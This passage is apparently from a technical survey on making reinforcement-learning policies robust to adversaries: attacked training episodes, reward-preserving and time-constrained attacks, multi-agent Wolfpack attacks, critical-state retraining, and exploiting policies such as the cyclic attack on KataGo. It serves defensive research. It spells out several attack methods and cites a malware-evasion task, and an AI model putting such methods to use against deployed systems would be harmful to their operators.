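Some later methods extend the approach by altering the policy's chosen action before the robot carries it out, as a faulty motor might. Nakanishi and colleagues group Pinto and colleagues' work with variational adversarial training, a 2025 method by Dong and colleagues, and with a 2024 method by Reddi and colleagues that limits how rationally the players behave. VALT's softened attacker also draws on the idea of limited rationality, so research on pushes and research on false observations now share a remedy for unstable training.

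Chung and Zhang describe earlier work on electricity networks in which attackers changed the settings of solar inverters, and a learned policy adjusted the unaffected devices to restore the voltage balance. In another study, the attacker looked for the smallest change in control settings that would destabilize a small network, and the defender trained against it. Both attacks change the equipment's settings, so penalizing the policy for reacting to false readings wouldn't directly address them.

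### Choosing between attacked episodes and a penalty

A penalty is the simpler method to try first because it needs no attacker network or extra episodes. On Ant, it also protected the policy far better than ATLA alone. ATLA needs a second policy network for the attacker, with its own critic and settings. Zhang and colleagues had to search over the attacker's learning rates and give the policy a stronger incentive to explore. When episodes are hard to collect, as they would be on a physical robot, VALT is more practical than ATLA.

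Training on attacked episodes is worthwhile, despite its drawbacks, when the policy takes a route that is vulnerable to attack, a problem SA-Reg doesn't address. The attacked episodes include falls from the narrow bridge, so the policy can learn to take the detour instead. It can also learn this from WocaR-RL's worst-case critic.

A stronger penalty doesn't replace alternating training. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight step by step and never matched ATLA with memory. At the highest weight, the return without an attack fell to 1,436, compared with 3,705 at the weight they chose. ATLA with memory did best with a moderate penalty added, so a defender who can run alternating training has good reason to use both.

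The return against the current attacker often looks good even when a run is failing. The defender should therefore also periodically freeze a copy of the policy and train a new attacker against it from scratch. If the new attacker does far more damage than the training attacker, the training attacker has become too weak, and the defender can restart that attacker or try PA-ATLA. If old attackers start to work again, the run is probably cycling. If the return without an attack also falls and doesn't recover, the attacks are probably too strong or too frequent for the policy to learn from.

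## Setting the strength and timing of training attacks

A policy learns nothing new from a training attack that is too weak, because it already handles that attack. If the attack is too strong, the policy's rewards no longer indicate which actions are better. This may be why Behzadan and Munir's agents didn't recover from the most frequent attacks.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a strong attack can stop an agent from learning. The attack can make the task unsolvable, so that even the best policy adapted to the attack would fail. It can also leave the task solvable but keep the agent in a poor region of the environment that it never escapes.

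No single attack strength suits a whole episode. On open ground, the agent can recover from an attack that hides nearly all the information in an observation, but the same attack makes the narrow bridge impossible to cross. If a detour is only slightly worse than the bridge, strong attacks near the bridge can teach the policy to take the detour. If the bridge is the only route, attacks on it must be weak enough that the agent can still cross.

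### How much reward an attack must leave

Schott and colleagues' answer is to limit the damage an attack may do instead of its size. They call an attack $\xi$ reward-preserving for a state $s$ and action $a$ if

$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q^*_{\text{nom}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $Q^*_{\text{nom}}$ is the best return attainable with no attacker, and $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ is the best return attainable under the most damaging attack the budget allows. $Q^*_{\xi}$ is the best return that a policy adapted to $\xi$ can achieve. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that must remain.

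Suppose the nominal value is 100, the worst-case value is 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. An attack must then leave at least $10 + 0.6 \times (100 - 10) = 64$ attainable. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 allows every attack in the budget, while setting it to 1 allows only attacks under which an adapted policy can still attain 100.

The rule concerns the reward a policy could earn after adapting to an attack. If the current policy earns only 20 under an attack but could still reach 64, it can gain up to 44 by learning.

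The choice of $\alpha$ also affects which route the policy learns to take. Suppose the bridge and a detour have these values:

| | Bridge | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 90 |
| Most damaging attack in the budget | 10 | 60 |
| Minimum left when $\alpha = 0.6$ | 64 | 78 |
| Minimum left when $\alpha = 0.9$ | 91 | 87 |

If each attack leaves only the minimum, the policy learns to take the detour when $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the bridge when it is 0.9. In general, it learns to take the detour if the detour's advantage in the worst case is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its disadvantage without an attack. Here the advantage is 50 and the disadvantage is 10, so the advantage exceeds the threshold of $1.5 \times 10 = 15$ for $\alpha = 0.6$ but not the threshold of $9 \times 10 = 90$ for $\alpha = 0.9$. Schott and colleagues prove this condition with a small correction for attacks that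 leave more than the minimum.

If the attack budget is so large that the worst attack cuts both routes to 10, the minimum at $\alpha = 0.6$ is 64 for the bridge and 58 for the detour, so the bridge again scores higher. Schott and colleagues prove that when the worst attack reduces every state and action to the same value, the policy that is best without an attacker is also best under reward-preserving attacks. Training in this case can teach a policy to cope with false readings on its usual route, but it doesn't reward switching to a safer one.

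### A critic that predicts the return for each attack size

Checking the definition exactly would require finding the best policy for every possible attack. The program instead estimates returns for a reference policy, a copy that lags behind the current policy. It takes each attack's direction from an ordinary gradient attack and uses two critics to set the attack's size $\eta$.

The first critic, $Q_c(s,\eta)$, predicts the return if every attack in the rest of the episode has size $\eta$. The second, $Q_\alpha(s,\eta)$, predicts the return if the attack has size $\eta$ now and follows the reward-preserving rule afterwards. At each step, the program looks for the largest size that satisfies

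$$Q_\alpha(s,\eta) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,\eta_{\max}) + \alpha\,Q_c(s,0)$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the budget. If the first critic predicts 10 for the full budget and 100 for no attack, the right-hand side is again 64. The program tries 40 sizes, starting at the budget and shrinking by a quarter each time. With a budget of 0.3, the first three are 0.3, 0.225 and 0.169. If the second critic predicts 55, 66 and 75 for them, the limit for this step is 0.225.

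The program draws the attack's size at random from an exponential distribution, with 99% of draws falling below that limit. The average draw is about 22% of the limit, so most training attacks are much milder than $\alpha$ alone suggests. The occasional larger draws give the critics examples from the whole range of sizes.

Fine-tuning starts from a trained policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy under these attacks and store each state, action, attack size, reward and next state.
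2. Update the policy on the new steps with an ordinary algorithm, here SAC.
3. Update both critics on stored steps. Steps count for more if the reference policy would have been more likely than the current policy to take the same action.
4. Move the reference policy's weights a tenth of the way towards the current policy's.

The critics have to keep learning because the policy starts to visit new states. If their predictions become wrong there, the strength of the chosen attacks may fall to zero or jump to the maximum, and the policy can lose the robustness it had gained.

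### Results on one robot

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah. They trained one SAC policy for 20 million steps without attacks, then fine-tuned copies for 30 million steps with different attack settings, using three random seeds per setting. The main attack changes the observation with one gradient step that lowers the critic's value estimate for the policy's action, and its budget limits the overall size of that change.

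Policies trained against a fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size and did less well against much weaker or stronger attacks. Drawing the size uniformly at random gave broader protection. The reward-preserving method did better still with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and $\alpha = 0.6$ gave the best results across attack sizes. The policy trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ also earned more reward than the random-size policies without an attack. Policies trained with fixed or random sizes did slightly better at some test strengths, but worse without an attack or under stronger attacks.

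This evidence is promising but narrow, because it comes from one robot and one starting policy, and Schott and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by comparing settings on the same task. They tested against two gradient attacks and random noise, but not against a learned attacker such as SA-RL, which has broken policies that withstood gradient attacks. HalfCheetah is also a mild test of the central idea because a single mistake can't end its episodes, so Hopper would be more informative.

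Schott and colleagues' method makes attacks weaker in critical states, whereas WocaR-RL's state weights make its penalty stronger there. The two approaches are compatible because a penalty doesn't interfere with the rewards the policy learns from. Neither accounts for the time within an episode. Schott and colleagues' critics receive the state and the attack size but not the time step, so the same state gets the same attack limit early or late in an episode, even if a mistake does more harm at one time than the other.

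### Raising the strength gradually

A curriculum changes the attack strength during training instead of from state to state. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) raises the attack budget from zero to its full value over the first half of training. Its method, GRAD, trains for 10 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so attacks reach full strength after 5 million. The policy can first learn the task and then adapt to attacks only slightly stronger than those it already handles.

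A fixed schedule can still strengthen attacks faster than the policy adapts. Schott and colleagues describe A2P-SAC, a 2024 method by Liu, Kuang and Wang that strengthens the attacker when the policy is doing well and weakens it when training becomes unstable. PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues, applies a related idea to whole environments. Its teacher proposes environments in which one agent does much better than another, which favours tasks that are hard but solvable.

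A curriculum gives the policy time to adapt, but it normally ends with the full budget in every state. If the policy must cross a bridge and the full budget makes that impossible, it will still fail after a slower start. A defender could raise the budget gradually and also apply a reward-preserving limit within it. GRAD's experiments don't show how much its schedule contributes, because they include no comparison with training at full strength from the start.

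### Disturbances that change slowly

The usual budget lets an attacker push a reading fully up at one step and fully down at the next. Many real disturbances are steadier. Wind, for example, usually keeps roughly the same direction from one moment to the next. A policy trained against abrupt swings may become too cautious for the disturbances it will encounter in use.

GRAD therefore adds a second limit. If $\delta_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

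$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t\| \le \bar{\varepsilon}$$

The new limit $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is usually a fifth of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 for a reading, the error can then change by at most 0.01 per step. It takes five steps to go from zero to full size, and ten to go from full size in one direction to full size in the other. The attacker therefore has to start before the robot reaches the bridge for the error to be largest there. The new limit has no effect if $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is at least $2\varepsilon$.

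Liang and colleagues (2023) found that a policy trained with WocaR-RL did worse against a tightly restricted attacker and improved as they relaxed the limit. Like a larger budget doing less damage, this suggests that the search for the unrestricted attack was weak. The smaller set of choices probably made the search easier, and a steady push in one direction is an effective way to topple a robot.

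GRAD also changes how the policy and attacker train. Alternating training uses only the latest version of each, whereas GRAD keeps a growing collection of both and repeats these steps:

1. Play every policy against every attacker and record the average returns.
2. Calculate an equilibrium, which is a pair of mixtures where neither side could do better by switching to another member of its collection.
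3. Train a new policy against attackers drawn from the attackers' mixture, and add it to the collection.
4. Train a new attacker against policies drawn from the policies' mixture, and add it too.

This stops the cycling in the signpost example. Once the collections contain a policy that follows the sign and one that does the opposite, along with an attacker that reverses the sign and one that leaves it alone, the equilibrium uses each policy and each attacker with probability one half. The mixed policy earns 5 on average against either attacker, and no attacker can reduce that average. Liang and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches an approximate equilibrium when the episode length and the number of actions are finite. The proof doesn't cover their robots, which have continuous actions.

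Across five simulated robots, GRAD's average return under restricted attacks on observations was 45% higher than that of the strongest earlier method. Liang and colleagues also tried a variant that applies the second limit to the average of the last ten changes. These were the returns:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
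| WocaR-RL | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD beats the better of the two methods it was compared with by between 5% (on HalfCheetah) and 36% (on Humanoid). It isn't clear how much of this comes from the limit on sudden changes, because GRAD also uses a collection of opponents and trains for longer, at 10 or 20 million steps compared with 2 or 10 million for the alternating methods. A run takes about 20 hours on one V100 GPU for the smaller robots and 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid.

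Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, apply the same kind of limit to the robot's physics. Their adversary controls three physical settings, which in a pendulum might include the mass and length of the rod. Each setting ranges from 0 to 1, and the settings together can move by at most 0.001 per step, so moving one setting across its full range takes at least 1,000 steps. The resulting changes resemble gradual wear, whereas earlier methods allowed a rod to be heavy at one step and light at the next.

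When the policy knows the current settings, the problem becomes an ordinary game with the settings as part of the state, and repeated value updates converge to a single solution. A policy that doesn't know the settings and uses only the current state may be unable to act optimally. Zouitine and colleagues tried both versions and a third, in which the policy also receives the previous state and action so that it can infer the settings from how the robot just moved.

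They tested these versions on five robots with ten seeds each. In the table, a score of 0 matches ordinary training and a score of 1 matches M2TD3, an earlier method that trains against the worst physical settings without limiting how fast they change.

| Training | Worst slow drift | Average over fixed settings | Worst fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 1.47 | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
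| M2TD3, settings known | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| Slow drift, state only | 2.90 | 2.91 | 1.02 |
| Slow drift, previous step added | 2.10 | 2.23 | 0.58 |
| Slow drift, settings known | 3.07 | 3.12 | 0.39 |

Training against slow drift nearly tripled the gain over ordinary training when the test also used slow drift. The two versions with known settings give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how fast the training adversary could move. The slow-drift version did much better under drift (3.07 versus 1.39) but worse at the worst fixed settings (0.39 versus 1.31).

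The state-only version matched M2TD3 on average at the worst fixed settings, but the results differed widely between robots. It scored higher than M2TD3 on HalfCheetah (1.49 to 1.00), but on Ant it lost the whole benefit of robust training (−0.06 to 1.00).

The first two columns are also very similar. This suggests that the drifting adversary could do little within an episode, so the drift test mostly measured average performance. Such a limit makes sense only if the defender has good reason to expect slow changes, because a real attacker who can alter readings at will can also change them abruptly.

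Both methods concern time, but neither involves choosing when to attack. The adversary may act at every step, and the limit only constrains each disturbance relative to the one before it.

### Choosing which steps to attack

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) trains teams of cooperating agents in battles from the video game StarCraft II against an attacker that chooses when to attack. The attacker replaces the agents' actions instead of altering their observations. It first forces one randomly chosen agent to take the worst action for the team. For the next three steps, it does the same to the agents most likely to help that agent.

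To find those helpers, the program calculates how much each teammate's action values would shift if the team learned from the first loss, and picks the teammates with the largest shifts.

A planner decides when the attack starts. It is a transformer network that has learned from recorded battles to predict the next states. For each of the next 20 possible starting steps, the program estimates $\Delta_t$, the total loss in the team's value over the four steps of an attack that starts at $t$. It then starts an attack at the current step with probability

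$$P_t = \frac{e^{\Delta_t/T}}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19} e^{\Delta_l/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the attacker favours the most damaging step. Suppose an attack now would do 2 units of damage and an attack at any of the other 19 steps would do 1. The probability of attacking now is almost 1 with $T = 0.1$, about 0.28 with $T = 0.5$ and 0.055 with $T = 10$, which is close to picking at random. Each episode allows only a fixed number of attacks, so the attacker gains by waiting if a later attack would do more damage. The timing rules of Lin and Kos use only the current state, so they can't compare attacking now with attacking later.

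The matching defence, WALL, continues training a team under these attacks. For every method, Lee and colleagues took a team already trained for 1 million steps with QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperating agents, and trained it for another 3 million. The table gives average win rates, in percent, on six maps. The "varied attackers" are learned attackers that each target one agent at a time, and ROMANCE is an earlier defence that trains against them.

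| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Varied attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no attacks | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The last column favours WALL because it trained on the same kind of attack, though the test attackers came from separate training runs. In the other columns, which are better evidence, WALL beat the team trained on random attacks when both faced random attacks, and beat ROMANCE against the attackers ROMANCE had trained on.

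On the two maps where methods differed most, Lee and colleagues attacked at random steps instead of steps chosen by the planner, keeping the number of attacks the same. The random attacks did less damage, and the teams that trained on them were less robust. This is direct evidence that timing matters in training as well as in testing.

However, the most damaging choice wasn't always the best one for training. A very low temperature concentrated the attacks on a few steps and left teams weaker against others, and a temperature of 0.5 worked best. Choosing the first victim at random also produced more robust teams than always choosing the agent whose mistake would do the most harm. On one of the maps, attacking three helpers at once gave the best result and attacking four made learning deteriorate, so attacks can also be too strong because they target too many helpers.

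Nobody has shown that the planner works as well for false observations. It would have to predict both how much harm a mistake would do at each step and whether a false observation could cause that mistake.

### Restarting training at critical steps

A defender can also give the policy more practice at critical steps instead of attacking them, but must first find those steps. EDGE, a method by Guo and colleagues, records many episodes and fits a statistical model that relates their steps to the final reward. According to *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), EDGE handles long episodes poorly and needs a new model for each episode it explains.

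StateMask trains a separate mask network to replace the policy's actions with random ones as often as possible without changing the policy's total reward. In Pong, the mask network learns to replace actions while the ball travels towards the opponent and to leave them alone when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle. The probability that it leaves an action alone measures how critical the step is. The method needs no access to the policy's weights or critic.

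The original version needs a constrained optimization to keep the two rewards equal. In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) simplify this by assuming that a random action is on average never better than the policy's own, so interference can't raise the expected return. The mask network can then maximize the reward plus a small bonus for each replaced action. It trained in 16.8% less time on average and found critical steps about as accurately as the original. The researchers measured accuracy by randomizing the actions at the steps the network rated highest and seeing how much reward the agent lost.

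RICE uses the result to refine a trained policy. With a probability of 25% or 50%, it runs the policy, finds the most critical state of that episode and restarts the simulator there. Otherwise the episode starts normally. The policy then trains with PPO and earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which encourages it to try new behaviour.

StateMask's own repair method restarts only from critical states and has no such bonus. The table compares the two methods on four simulated robots and four applications. Higher scores are better. The malware score measures how often an agent's altered malware evades a detector.

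| Task | Before | More PPO training | StateMask repair | RICE, random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Reacher | −5.8 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
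| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Malware evasion (%) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

StateMask's repair made the network defence and driving policies worse. Cheng and colleagues (2024) attribute this to overfitting, because a policy that trains only from critical states gets too little practice at the rest of the task. RICE also did poorly when every episode started from a critical state. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, RICE's lead over further ordinary training was under 1%. The lead was much larger in the applications, where choosing critical states instead of random ones also made a clear difference.

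These scores measure ordinary reward, so they show that RICE can repair a policy's own mistakes but not that the policy will withstand an attack. The mask network receives only the current state, so it identifies critical states. It can identify a critical moment only if the state indicates how much of the episode remains.

Training at critical states could still help against attacks if the defender also falsified the observations there. Cheng and colleagues note that RICE wastes effort on critical states where the policy already takes the best action, and they suggest filtering these out. But that filter could remove states where the policy needs robustness training. A policy crossing a bridge may act correctly whenever it reads its position accurately, yet step off when the reading is slightly wrong.

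## Fine-tuning game-playing policies against opponents that exploit them

An exploiting opponent can defeat its victim by choosing its own position and moves well, though it can't edit what the victim observes. A fix to the victim's policy therefore has to work against every legal way of playing, most of which never come up in training.

### How legal moves cause failures

Training an exploiter works like training an attacker on observations: the victim's policy $\pi_v$ stays fixed and becomes part of the environment. If the exploiter takes action $a$ in state $s$ while the victim takes action $b$, the exploiter faces the transition rule

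$$p_{\text{exp}}(s'|s,a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b|s)\,p(s'|s,a,b)$$

The attacker only needs to be able to play against the victim. *Adversarial Policies* trained exploiters with PPO for 20 million steps and rewarded them only at the end of each episode, positively for a win and negatively for a loss or a draw. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents.

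One of these exploiters, the blocker, beat a runner without ever standing up. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed value. The table gives the share of episodes the runner lost.

| Runner | Against a normal blocker | Against the exploiting blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Blocker hidden | 78% | 1% |

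The exploiter wins only when the runner can observe it, even though the runner needs to observe a normal blocker to get past it. Through training, the exploiter had learned particular postures that made the runner fall over. A blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of episodes, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the exploiter's wins.

The exploiter did worse where the rules left it less freedom. In a sumo contest, a humanoid that falls over loses at once, so the exploiter learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but the kneeling exploiter did worse than normal opponents against the other two victims. It was even less successful in a version of the contest with four-legged robots, where 15 numbers in the victim's observation describe the opponent's joints, instead of 24. *Adversarial Policies* suggests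 that a policy is easier to exploit when the opponent controls more of its input.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this idea more directly. In a simple game about reaching a target, they found no successful exploiter until they let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. Exploiters succeeded when there were 50 or 100 possible messages, but not when there were 10. An ideal player would ignore the messages, but they gave the attacker another way to influence the victim.

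### Training on one opponent or on a mixture

Fine-tuning the runner against the exploiting blocker cut the exploiter's win rate from 87% to about 10%. In one of the two approaches the researchers tried, the runner played only the exploiter and lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. A network uses the same weights for every kind of episode, so training on one kind can overwrite what it learned from others.

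A second runner was fine-tuned against either the exploiter or a normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode. It resisted the exploiter about as well as the first runner did and kept most of its ability against the normal blocker, which beat it in 57% of episodes, compared with 48% before fine-tuning.

Neither runner withstood a new attack. The researchers trained another exploiter against each, and the new exploiters won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it. *Adversarial Policies* treats this as a partial success because the fine-tuned runner no longer fell from confusion alone. However, a defender who only cares about winning has gained little, and the experiment covers one contest and one original victim.

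Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a more severe case of forgetting in StarCraft II. Their attackers control neutral units, which take no side in the battle but can disturb it by moving around. Retraining a team against three such attackers raised its win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. If attackers appear in a fraction $q$ of battles, the retrained team wins more often overall only if

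$$0.80q + 0.35(1-q) > 0.95(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must exceed 43%. A defender who expects attacks to be rare would do better to leave this team alone.

If a new opponent learns to exploit the fine-tuned policy, the defender can fine-tune again. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that repeated rounds do not always converge, even in simple two-player games. The cause is the same cycling that can affect alternating training against observation attackers.

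### Training against many opponents at once

Czempin and Gleave suspected that fine-tuning fails because the policy meets too few kinds of opponent. Their method trains one policy against a population of $n$ opponents, which differ only in their random starting weights. It alternates between two stages:

1. Freeze the main policy and train every opponent against it.
2. Freeze the opponents and train the main policy against all of them.

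They tested it on Laser Tag, a game in which two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. They compared it with self-play, in which a policy trains against itself. Each main policy trained for 25 million steps, and then new exploiters trained against it for up to 50 million. Against self-play policies, the exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore them. Against a policy trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many. Each further increase in the number of opponents helped less.

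Every opponent trains for as many steps as the main policy, so training with a population of 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as self-play but only roughly doubles the computation needed for an attack. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile if the defender has plenty of computing power and can limit how often outsiders play against the policy.

Population training also only delayed the exploiters. Those that kept training eventually beat the population-trained policies on average. The exploiters' average results against the self-play policies got worse after 20 million steps, probably because their training became unstable.

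In the game with messages, training against two opponents protected the policy as well as training against sixteen. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game has than on the size of its observations.

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) provides evidence that the number of opponents can matter less than whether they learn. In the paper's game, six agents share a resource that arrives one unit at a time, and each agent either claims the unit or yields it. A sole claimer gets the whole unit. If several agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has the least. A selfish agent can therefore take everything from a team that always yields.

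Savcı trained teams in four ways, then trained a new selfish agent against each finished team. The score is that agent's share of the resource divided by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means the agent took everything.

| Opponents in training | Score when $c = 0.3$ | Score when $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| A script that always claims | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| One learned exploiter, four, or a league | about 1.48 for each | 1.18 to 1.46 |

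The league is a growing collection of all past exploiters. At these two settings, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a single exploiter that kept learning alongside the team. However, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed with five runs per method in a small game. Savcı also found that training with a single exploiter varied more from run to run, and used the league for the main results.

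The protection in those results is also incomplete, and Savcı describes it as deterrence, not immunity. With $c = 0.9$, a league-trained team held a newly trained selfish agent to a score of 1.20, but a script that always claimed scored 3.93. The team had learned to contest claims, so the trained agent waited until the end of the episode, when the team had little time left to retaliate. The script kept claiming regardless.

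### PATROL: aiming for an equilibrium

Guo and colleagues take a different approach with PATROL. Like GRAD, it looks for an equilibrium, but among all possible policies instead of within a collection of trained ones. If $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ are the equilibrium policies in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the first player's average return $V$ satisfies

$$V(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \le V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \le V(\pi_1^*, \pi_2)$$

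for every alternative $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The right-hand inequality is the robustness guarantee, because it means that no opponent can push the return of $\pi_1^*$ below the equilibrium value. The robot that ignores the sign at the fork has a guarantee of this kind, since it earns 5 on average against any attacker.

Guo and colleagues prove that their training method, PATROL, converges to an equilibrium in the limit. Real training runs stop long before that, and the proof doesn't show how much a good exploiter could still gain against the policy at the point where training stops. On games ranging from simple matrix games to simulated robots and StarCraft II, PATROL withstood existing exploiters better than self-play did, and it also did better in normal play.

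Peng and colleagues tested PATROL against their neutral attackers on a StarCraft II map with one soldier on each side. Under attack, an undefended policy won 4% of battles and a policy trained with PATROL won 82%. Against attackers retrained at a different density, the PATROL policy won only 38%. It still won 98% of battles without an attack, so it didn't suffer the forgetting that simple retraining caused. The proof covers games with two opposed players, and neutral units are a third party, so the drop doesn't contradict it, but it does show how much the guarantee depends on the defender having modelled the right game. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to attackers with only partial control of the opponent, and also offers a defence with a proof.

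### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough attempt to repair a policy against opponents that exploit it. They worked on KataGo, an open-source Go program, and chose Go because it should favour the defender. KataGo plays far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a perfect player would beat both normal and exploiting opponents.

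In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Each pass of this search is called a visit. Training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search favors and the results of the games. More visits make KataGo stronger but slower, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

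The cyclic attack defeats it in these steps:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere because its network misjudges the danger.
5. The attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures all of it.

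*ResTNet* (2024) notes that such rings usually cover a wide area of the board, so judging them correctly requires information from distant points. Human players recognize the danger easily. The original attacking program loses to amateurs, yet it beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and in 72% when KataGo used 10 million.

To train such attackers, researchers start with a weak version of the victim that uses few visits, and double the visits each time the attacker wins often enough. The attacker makes 600 visits per move. Its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the attacker has no access to the network's weights and can't compute gradients through it.

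### Starting games from attack positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, added a defence to the program's official training in December 2022:

1. Write down board positions that contain the rings from the cyclic attack.
2. Start 0.08% of self-play games from these positions and the rest normally.
3. Train on all the games in the usual way.
4. Add positions from new attacks as people find them.

The share of games that start this way later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This method needs no attacker during training because KataGo plays both sides from the dangerous position, and the result shows whether the ring was safe. However, somebody has to supply the positions.

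The original attacker stopped working, but new ones succeeded. In the table, "visits" means KataGo's visits per move. The last column is the attacker's total training computation, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, divided by the training computation of the KataGo network.

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
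| June 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo makes a move that lets the attacker capture two stones, after which KataGo needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's training included this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

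Training the May 2024 network on positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack as well worked against both. The gift attack's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network until it formed a larger, oblong ring. This took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, or about 0.7% of the computation behind the network it defeated. The new attacker's win rate was still rising when they stopped.

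The larger-ring attacker also beat the older December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The attacker trained specifically against that network won only 27%, even though it had more training. The network was therefore more vulnerable than the 27% win rate suggested.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues wanted a defence that doesn't rely on people to find positions, so they automated the search for attacks. They started with the undefended June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker, then repeated two stages for nine rounds:

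1. Fine-tune KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, which stays frozen, and 82% in self-play. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
2. Fine-tune the attacker against the new, frozen KataGo network. Stop when the attacker wins most games at a chosen number of visits or reaches a limit on computation.

Self-play made up 82% of the training games to keep KataGo from forgetting normal play. It supplied about 90% of the training data, because KataGo trains on both sides' moves in self-play but only on its own moves in games against the attacker. In preliminary tests, a self-play share of 80% or less often weakened KataGo's normal play considerably, while 95% or more slowed its progress against the attacker. Fine-tuning also used a tenth of KataGo's default learning rate, because the default caused a large initial drop in strength.

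At 256 visits, each new network soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained against, though it rarely reached 100%. It generally beat all the earlier attackers too, probably because the training data still included games from every previous round. This is an improvement on a cycle in which old attacks start to work again.

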